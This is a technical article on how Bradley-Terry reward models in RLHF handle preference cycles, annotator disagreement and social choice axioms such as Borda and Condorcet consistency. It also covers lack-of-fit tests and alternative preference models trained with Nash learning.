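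Over all prompts, adding a near-copy raised the outsider's log-odds against the remaining relative by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The near-copy thus took votes mostly from its relative, as Debreu's example predicts. Within each prompt, the shift was only 0.03 (interval −0.03 to 0.09), so pooling the prompts may account for much of the effect. In the human ratings in PRISM, the effect was clear for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

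The test closest to reward modelling used 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each summary had its own quality score, and some comparisons paired two summaries from the same policy. The multiplier for these pairs was 1.17, but only 1.02 and 1.08 when the researchers analysed the two parts of the dataset separately. Votes were also less decisive when the summaries were more alike, the reverse of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

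It is therefore reasonable to suspect that reward models exaggerate differences between near-copies relative to differences between responses that take different approaches, but nobody has shown this here.

### Cycles among three responses

Violations are most obvious when votes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some of the best-known human datasets can't be used to measure how often this happens. HelpSteer2 has only two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. InstructGPT's annotators ranked the responses to each prompt, and pairs taken from a single ranking can't form a cycle.

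Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but they report cycle rates for language models acting as judges, with 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. We can't assume that people have similar rates. Swapping the order of the answers lowered the accuracy of Llama and Gemini by about 2 percentage points and barely affected GPT-4o, so some of the cycles may reflect a preference for one position.

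A human cycle rate would be hard to interpret on its own, because annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model also produce cycles by chance. If three responses are spaced one logit apart and each pair gets one vote, the votes form a cycle 13% of the time. If the responses are equally good, they form one 25% of the time.

The model requires cycles in the two directions to be equally common, which is equivalent to the product rule. In the first example, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" occurs 6.4% of the time, and so does the reverse cycle. A clear imbalance between the directions would be evidence against the model, but a high overall rate of cycles might only mean that the responses are closely matched.

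### Curation that removes cycles

Developers sometimes remove inconsistent labels before training. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They trained a "gold" reward model on pairs that people had checked. One of their filters keeps a pair if its label agrees with this model and with either language-model judges or a second reward model. They also "corrected or down-weighted" labels that formed cycles and contradicted the gold model.

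A reward model gives each response one number, so its scores can't produce a cycle of preferences. Using it to filter labels makes the remaining labels more like those a Bradley-Terry model can represent. If a Bradley-Terry model then fits the data well, that is partly because of the filter.

Filtering can also remove the disagreements needed to estimate how far apart two rewards are. Suppose annotators prefer the fuller answer in 730 of 1,000 similar pairs and the gold model always favours it. Discarding or reversing the other 270 labels makes the labels unanimous, so no finite difference in reward fits them best.

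The filtering seems to help reward models rank responses. The best model trained on the 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. But these benchmarks mostly test whether a model ranks responses in the right order, not whether the distances between its scores are accurate.

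### Separating scores from cycles

A lack-of-fit test checks whether data deviate from a model by more than chance would produce. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, base theirs on splitting any set of pairwise preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. For three responses, we add the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C, and that C beats A. The cyclic part for each pair is a third of this sum, which is zero if scores explain everything.

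| Comparison | Log-odds | Part explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C over A | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C account for the middle column. Most people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so their votes contain no majority cycle, but the product rule still fails. A majority cycle appears only if the cyclic part outweighs the scores.

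The test needs closed triples, which are sets of three responses in which people have compared every pair. If nobody has compared C with A, scores of 1.6, 0.6 and 0 reproduce the other two results perfectly, with no third result to test them against. A dataset in which each response appears in only one comparison has no closed triples.

Researchers also need repeated votes on each pair to tell cyclic preferences from noise, unless they already know how large the noise is or which responses are likely to form a cycle.

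Singh and Davidov designed their main test for numerical results, such as winning margins. It squares the difference between each pair's average result and the result the fitted scores predict, then adds up the squares over all pairs. In a simulation with 30 items and 10 comparisons per pair, it detected a small cyclic part 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the classic Kendall-Smith test, which counts cycles. Singh and Davidov also give a version for the Bradley-Terry model, which appears to work in early experiments, though they say it doesn't make full use of the fact that votes have only two outcomes.

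In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) developed an earlier test specifically for Bradley-Terry data and showed how much data is necessary. If each pair among *n* items gets *m* votes, the smallest violation that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). A few votes per pair can therefore be enough if there are many items. They also prove that a violation of order 1/√*n* can make the Bradley-Terry ranking differ from a ranking by average win rate. Arena's order held despite its violations, but this result shows that we can't assume that in general.

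Passing a lack-of-fit test is weak evidence that a model is right, because a small dataset may not reveal violations. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* therefore starts from the assumption that transitivity fails and tests whether the data are strong enough to reject it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 votes to 40. The test statistic is 4.03, just short of the 4.23 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 300 votes per pair and the same percentages, it is 12.1, well above the threshold. But this result would establish only weak transitivity, which supports only a ranking of A, B and C.

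### A test on single responses

A basic design would take three responses to one prompt and collect about 100 votes on each pair. The standard error would then be about 0.05 for each vote share and about 0.03 for the cyclic part of each pair.

Vote shares aren't quite the right scale for testing the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses are each one logit from the next, the model predicts shares of 73%, 73% and 88%, which give a cyclic part of about 0.03 even though the model holds exactly. Log-odds are a better scale. For fairly close responses, the standard error of their sum around the loop is about 0.35.

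That is too imprecise to detect an effect like Arena's from one prompt. If two near-copies are half a logit apart and votes between them are 1.37 times as decisive as the model predicts, the sum is only 0.19. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average sum falls to about 0.035, so the study could easily detect such an effect. The 30,000 votes needed would cost $15,000 at $0.50 each.

Each prompt would have two nearly identical responses and a third that takes a different approach. The researchers should put a small flaw in one of the near-copies so that they know in advance which is better. If they used the same votes to decide which is better, chance alone would tend to make the sums positive. They should also randomise which response appears on the left.

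One person can't give 100 independent votes on the same pair, because they would remember their earlier answers. The votes would have to come from many people, and pooled votes from people who disagree can violate the product rule even if each person's own choices satisfy it. A failed test would therefore show that no single set of rewards fits the group's choices, but not whether the Bradley-Terry model fits each annotator.

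## What the fitted reward means when people disagree

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses without mistakes. Sixty prefer A by 1 unit, and forty prefer B by 10 units. The vote is 60 to 40, so a Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 0.41 logits higher than B's. But B is better on average, by 3.4 units per person (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1). The reward difference would be the same if the forty preferred B by 0.1 units or by 1,000.

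If one annotator had made all these choices, a reward difference of 0.41 logits would mean that this person chooses A 60% of the time. But here sixty people always choose A and forty never do, so the difference reflects only how the group is split.

### One person's unit and another's

The figure of 3.4 is valid only if a unit means the same for everyone. Each person's utilities have their own zero and unit, as ratings on a slider do, and only the zero cancels when we subtract one option's utility from the other's. B is better on average if the forty care more than 1.5 times as much about the choice as the sixty do. If both groups care equally and the forty just use numbers ten times as large, A is better by 0.2 units. We can't tell from the votes whether the forty care more or only use larger numbers.

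*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person's log-odds of choosing one response over another equal η times the difference in utility, with the same η for everyone. These assumptions give everyone's utilities a common unit, but they also make a careful annotator count as having stronger preferences than a careless one who cares just as much.

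If the assumption is right, people make fewer mistakes when their preferences are stronger, so their mistakes give some information about intensity. Suppose the units in the first example are logits. The sixty now choose A only 73% of the time, while the forty almost always choose B, so B gets 56% of the votes and the higher reward. But this works only when the majority's preference is weak. If the sixty prefer A by 3 units, they choose it 95% of the time, and A gets 57% of the votes even though B is still better by 2.2 units on average.

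Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the problem comes from the curve relating differences in utility to choice probabilities. Unless that curve is a straight line, two populations can have identical choice frequencies but different average utilities, even with only two responses.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how much this can cost. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for the population where the method does worst. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

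$$
\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}
$$

With η = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the worst-case distortion is at least about η when η is large, which is twice the bound. When the policy has to stay close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less.

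Collecting more comparisons from each annotator would help, because with only one each, a developer can't tell an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of opinions, under some conditions on the structure of people's preferences. The developer would have to record which comparisons came from the same person.

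### Predicted wins equal observed wins

With three or more responses, it is less obvious what a pooled fit recovers. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of choices that favour *y* over *z*, and suppose annotators compare every pair equally often. At the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, a small change in any response's reward makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response *y*,

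$$
\sum_{z \ne y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \ne y} P(y, z)
$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for *y* per round of comparisons, and the right side is the number *y* actually gets per round. The two totals match for every response, even if the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

This determines the order of the rewards. If *y* has a higher reward than *y*′, then under the model *y* is more likely than *y*′ to beat any other response, and has a better than even chance of beating *y*′. So *y* has more predicted wins, and therefore more observed wins. The rewards rank responses by their average chance of winning, which is how the Borda count, a voting rule, ranks candidates.

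Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, for chess tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the Borda result for RLHF with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received, and the passing errors that make one person's answers unstable.

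*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the option most people rank first doesn't get the highest reward. Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But across all the pairwise comparisons, red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2, so fitting the model gives red the highest reward, at 1.55, compared with 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

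| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's two predictions add up to 140%, the same as its two observed shares, but each is off by 18 percentage points. Red's fitted reward is 0.31 logits higher than blue's, although most people prefer blue. This difference is neither a strength of preference nor the log-odds of any choice that people made.

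Without green, blue's reward would be 0.41 logits higher than red's. Adding green doesn't change anyone's preference between red and blue. Red overtakes blue only because everyone prefers red to green.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can also benefit from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If blue's three supporters pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 4 wins and green rises to 5. Blue still has 6, so it now gets the highest reward.

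### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count of a response *y* as the percentage of responses that each person likes less than *y*, averaged over everyone. Each person's utilities become ranks before the averaging, so nobody's choice of unit matters. But this imposes a common unit, because moving up one place in the ranking counts equally for everyone, however strongly or weakly they prefer one response to the other.

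Their main example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which are American aid for low-income students. A model trained on users' choices learns to mention the grants less often. Most users gain a little, while a few lose information that could decide whether they can afford college. Mentioning the grants would give higher average utility, but Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases.

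The Borda order matches the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, and a further mild condition holds. Opinions about Pell Grants vary much more than opinions about, say, how to format an essay, so the deviations don't all have the same distribution.

The fitted reward can rank options differently from average utility even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Suppose the 60% of people who favour blue value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, while the 40% who favour red value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0. The averages are 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green. The majority prefers the colour with the higher average in all three comparisons, yet the fitted reward puts red first.

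Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar conflict in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both. The combined reward contains a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, even though no annotator had said how much harm a helpful answer could justify.

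One proposed model predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single reward. In the best version, scoring responses by the low end of the range reduced the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A wide range can come from disagreement between people or from inconsistency within one person, and the method doesn't distinguish between them.

### Which pairs annotators compare

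The Borda result assumes that each response is compared with the same mix of other responses. In practice the mix depends on how the developer samples responses, and changing it can change the order of the rewards.

In the colour example, red leads only because it does so well against green. If annotators compare red with blue exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, red and blue get the same reward. If they compare them more often than that, blue leads. If the developer instead draws both colours in each pair at random from the same distribution, red leads when green makes up more than 20% of the draws, and blue leads when green makes up less.

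If one Bradley-Terry model described all the votes, a fit with enough data would match the preference rate for every pair, and comparing some pairs more often would only make their estimates more precise. When no single set of rewards fits every pair, minimising the loss means accepting larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the pairs compared more often get more weight.

A language model usually writes the responses, so it helps determine the mix that annotators compare. Suppose it produces four wordings of an answer that recommends red, four of an answer that recommends blue and only one of an answer that recommends green. If annotators compare all the wordings equally often, blue gets a higher reward than red. If the model produces four wordings of the green answer as well, red gets a higher reward than blue, even though people's opinions of the colours are the same.

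Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The rewards then barely change when someone adds another paraphrase of an existing response. But the developer has to decide which responses count as close, and two answers that differ only in the dose of a medicine should not be treated as close.

The sampling matters even more when the two responses in a pair depend on each other, as when a developer deliberately pairs certain kinds of answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit, however small η is.

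### Axioms that the fit violates

Social choice theorists evaluate voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should arguably have. Three of them have been central to the debate about RLHF:

- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, the rule ranks *a* above *b*.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking.
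- *Condorcet consistency*: if one response beats every other by majority vote, the rule ranks it first.

The colour example violates the second and third, since the majority ranks blue above red and red above green. It doesn't violate the first, Pareto optimality, which the Borda result guarantees when each response can have any reward. This is because a response that everyone prefers to another also does at least as well against all the rest.

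*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this guarantee no longer holds when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, as happens when developers train only the last layer of a reward model.

A simplified version of their proof uses three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of people like both features, the second twice as much as the first, so they rank *a* first and *c* last. The rest dislike the first feature and don't care about the second, so they rank *c* first and *a* last. People therefore split 60–40 on every pair. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of 0.27 and the second a weight of 0.

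Adding a near-copy of each response hardly changes the fit. The copy of *c* has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.01 more of the second. Everyone prefers it to *c*, the majority because it has more of the second feature and the minority because it has less of the first. But its fitted reward is lower than *c*'s, because only the first feature has a noticeable weight.

The same weights apply to every comparison, and the many divided votes outweigh the one unanimous vote. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with a broad family of convex losses, so replacing the logistic loss with another of these losses wouldn't help. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to more flexible rewards. In the example the two responses are almost identical, so the mistake does little harm. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common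 or serious they are in trained reward models.

Ge and colleagues also design a rule for weighted sums that satisfies both Pareto optimality, meaning it never overrides a unanimous preference, and pairwise majority consistency. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. However, it produces only a ranking and doesn't measure how far apart the responses are.

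### A defence based on single labels

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) says RLHF works well despite violating such basic axioms because real datasets have a special structure. The paper assumes that exactly one person labels each pair of responses to a prompt, and that the dataset covers every pair. Each response then wins or loses each comparison outright, so a response that beats all the others has the most wins and gets the highest reward. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency.

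But the majority in this theorem is a single person's label for each pair. Suppose that for each pair of colours, we pick one of the five people at random to label it. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so it wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. Blue has a 60% chance of winning each of its comparisons, so it wins both 36% of the time. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. The fitted reward is faithful to the labels in every case, but it is more likely to rank red first than blue, even though most people prefer blue.

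A reward model also pools similar pairs, so it effectively learns from many people's votes even if each pair has a single label. The assumption is therefore a doubtful explanation of RLHF's success. RLHF may instead have succeeded on tasks where annotators mostly agree. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency "largely incidental" and attribute it to developers not wanting to pay for several labels per pair.

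For datasets with several labels per pair, they recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, so blue would come first. If everyone supplies a complete ranking, the method satisfies all three axioms.

Taking the majority vote also discards the size of the majority. A pair that splits 51–49 becomes indistinguishable from one that splits 99–1, and the colours' labels become error-free, with blue above red and red above green. The developer gets an order that respects the majority but, as with annotators who never make mistakes, loses the information about distances.

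### Richer representations

The failure of Pareto optimality came from a reward that was too simple. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that letting the reward depend on more features solves one problem but exposes another.

The difference between a reward model's loss and the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every choice frequency can be divided into two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from treating different responses as the same. The *agreement cost* comes from choice frequencies that no single score can reproduce, even when the model can tell the responses apart.

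In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. A representation with one feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so the model must predict that each wins 50% of the time, when the first actually wins 33%. A representation with two features distinguishes all three, but the model still can't fit the votes because it requires the log-odds around the cycle to add up to zero, and they add up to 2.08.

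The best loss is the same in both cases. With one feature, the two kinds of response each win half the time on average, so the whole error is embedding loss. With two features, the model does best by giving all three responses the same reward, and the whole error is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues tested this with synthetic data and three real datasets of preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions to the representation, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

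This last finding needs careful interpretation, because a model could ignore the extra features in a richer representation. With unlimited data and a score that can be any function of the features, the lowest possible loss therefore can't rise. When it does rise in an experiment, the cause is presumably limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the score. A safer conclusion is that better features can't remove disagreement. A model needs features that distinguish a blunt answer from a gentle one before it can represent a preference between them, but it will still represent the same preference for everybody.

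### Learning preferences without a single score

A developer can instead train a model to predict the probability that people prefer one response to another, without scoring either one. The simplest version takes both responses as input together. It can represent cyclic preferences, but its prediction may depend on which response comes first, and comparing every pair among *K* responses takes on the order of *K*² runs of the model.

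Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their general preference model. It reads each response once and represents it by a list of numbers. With two numbers per response, (*a*, *b*) for *y* and (*a*′, *b*′) for *y*′, the prediction is

$$
\log \frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = a b' - b a'
$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is always 1, the formula becomes *a* − *a*′, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the three responses are arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next about 70% of the time. Longer lists of numbers add more terms of the same kind, and with enough terms the model can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds.

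On datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain preference cycles, the model predicted preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing. It also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that when each response is represented by two numbers, no response can beat every member of a cycle. The two numbers define an arrow, which beats only the arrows within half a turn of it in one direction, and the arrows in a cycle go all the way round. Longer lists of numbers help, but for any fixed length there is still some cycle for which no response can beat every member. This limitation is strange because people who disagree about three mediocre poems could easily agree that a fourth is better.

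Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward to the formula:

$$
\log \frac{P(y, y')}{P(y', y)} = r(y) - r(y') + v(y)^{\top} W\, v(y')
$$

Here *v*(*y*) is the list of numbers for *y*, and the matrix *W* makes the last term change sign when the responses swap places. The rewards are meant to capture what a ranking can explain, and the last term is meant to capture the cycles. Singh and Davidov use a similar split to test for lack of fit. A response can now beat every response in a cycle if its reward is high enough.

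They compared the three approaches on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of several responses.

| Preference model | Average score, Gemma 2B | Average score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General preference model, best version | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Reward plus cyclic part, best version | 57.6 | 71.0 |

The gains are small. Huang and colleagues emphasise the questions with several equally good answers, where the Llama model's score rose from 73.53 to 74.51. All scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the improvement appears to come from a single question. Removing one of the method's components raised the Llama average to 71.25 in one version, which suggests differences of this size may not mean much. The benchmark mostly tests ranking, so it provides little evidence of whether the model has learned real cycles.

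The two parts of the formula aren't fully separate either. The last term is purely cyclic only if the lists of numbers average to zero across responses. In one trained model the averages were about 0.13 and −0.51, so some of the ranking had ended up in that term. A developer who took *r* as the response's overall quality would miss that part of the ranking.

Policy training has to change too, because there is no longer a single reward to maximise. The usual replacement, Nash learning from human feedback, searches for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. In practice, the policy trains against responses from its own earlier versions. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution in the colour example is to answer blue every time. If three responses form a perfectly even cycle, the solution is to give each a third of the time.

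Huang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a related method. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 52.2% with their preference model and a training schedule designed for it, compared with 48.8% with a Bradley-Terry model and the standard schedule. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the preference model from that of the schedule, and a GPT model judged the responses.

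Nash learning does have a theoretical advantage. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case distortion is about η/2, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, even when the policy has to stay near its starting model. Like other methods that maximise a win rate, it also doesn't need the distances between responses.

But a preference model doesn't score each response on its own. It predicts only how a response would do against another, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a response is good enough to show a user or keep in a training set. It also still ignores how strongly each person prefers one response to another. If sixty people always choose A and forty always choose B, a general preference model correctly learns that A wins 60% of the time, and Nash learning without a penalty gives everyone A, however strongly the forty prefer B.
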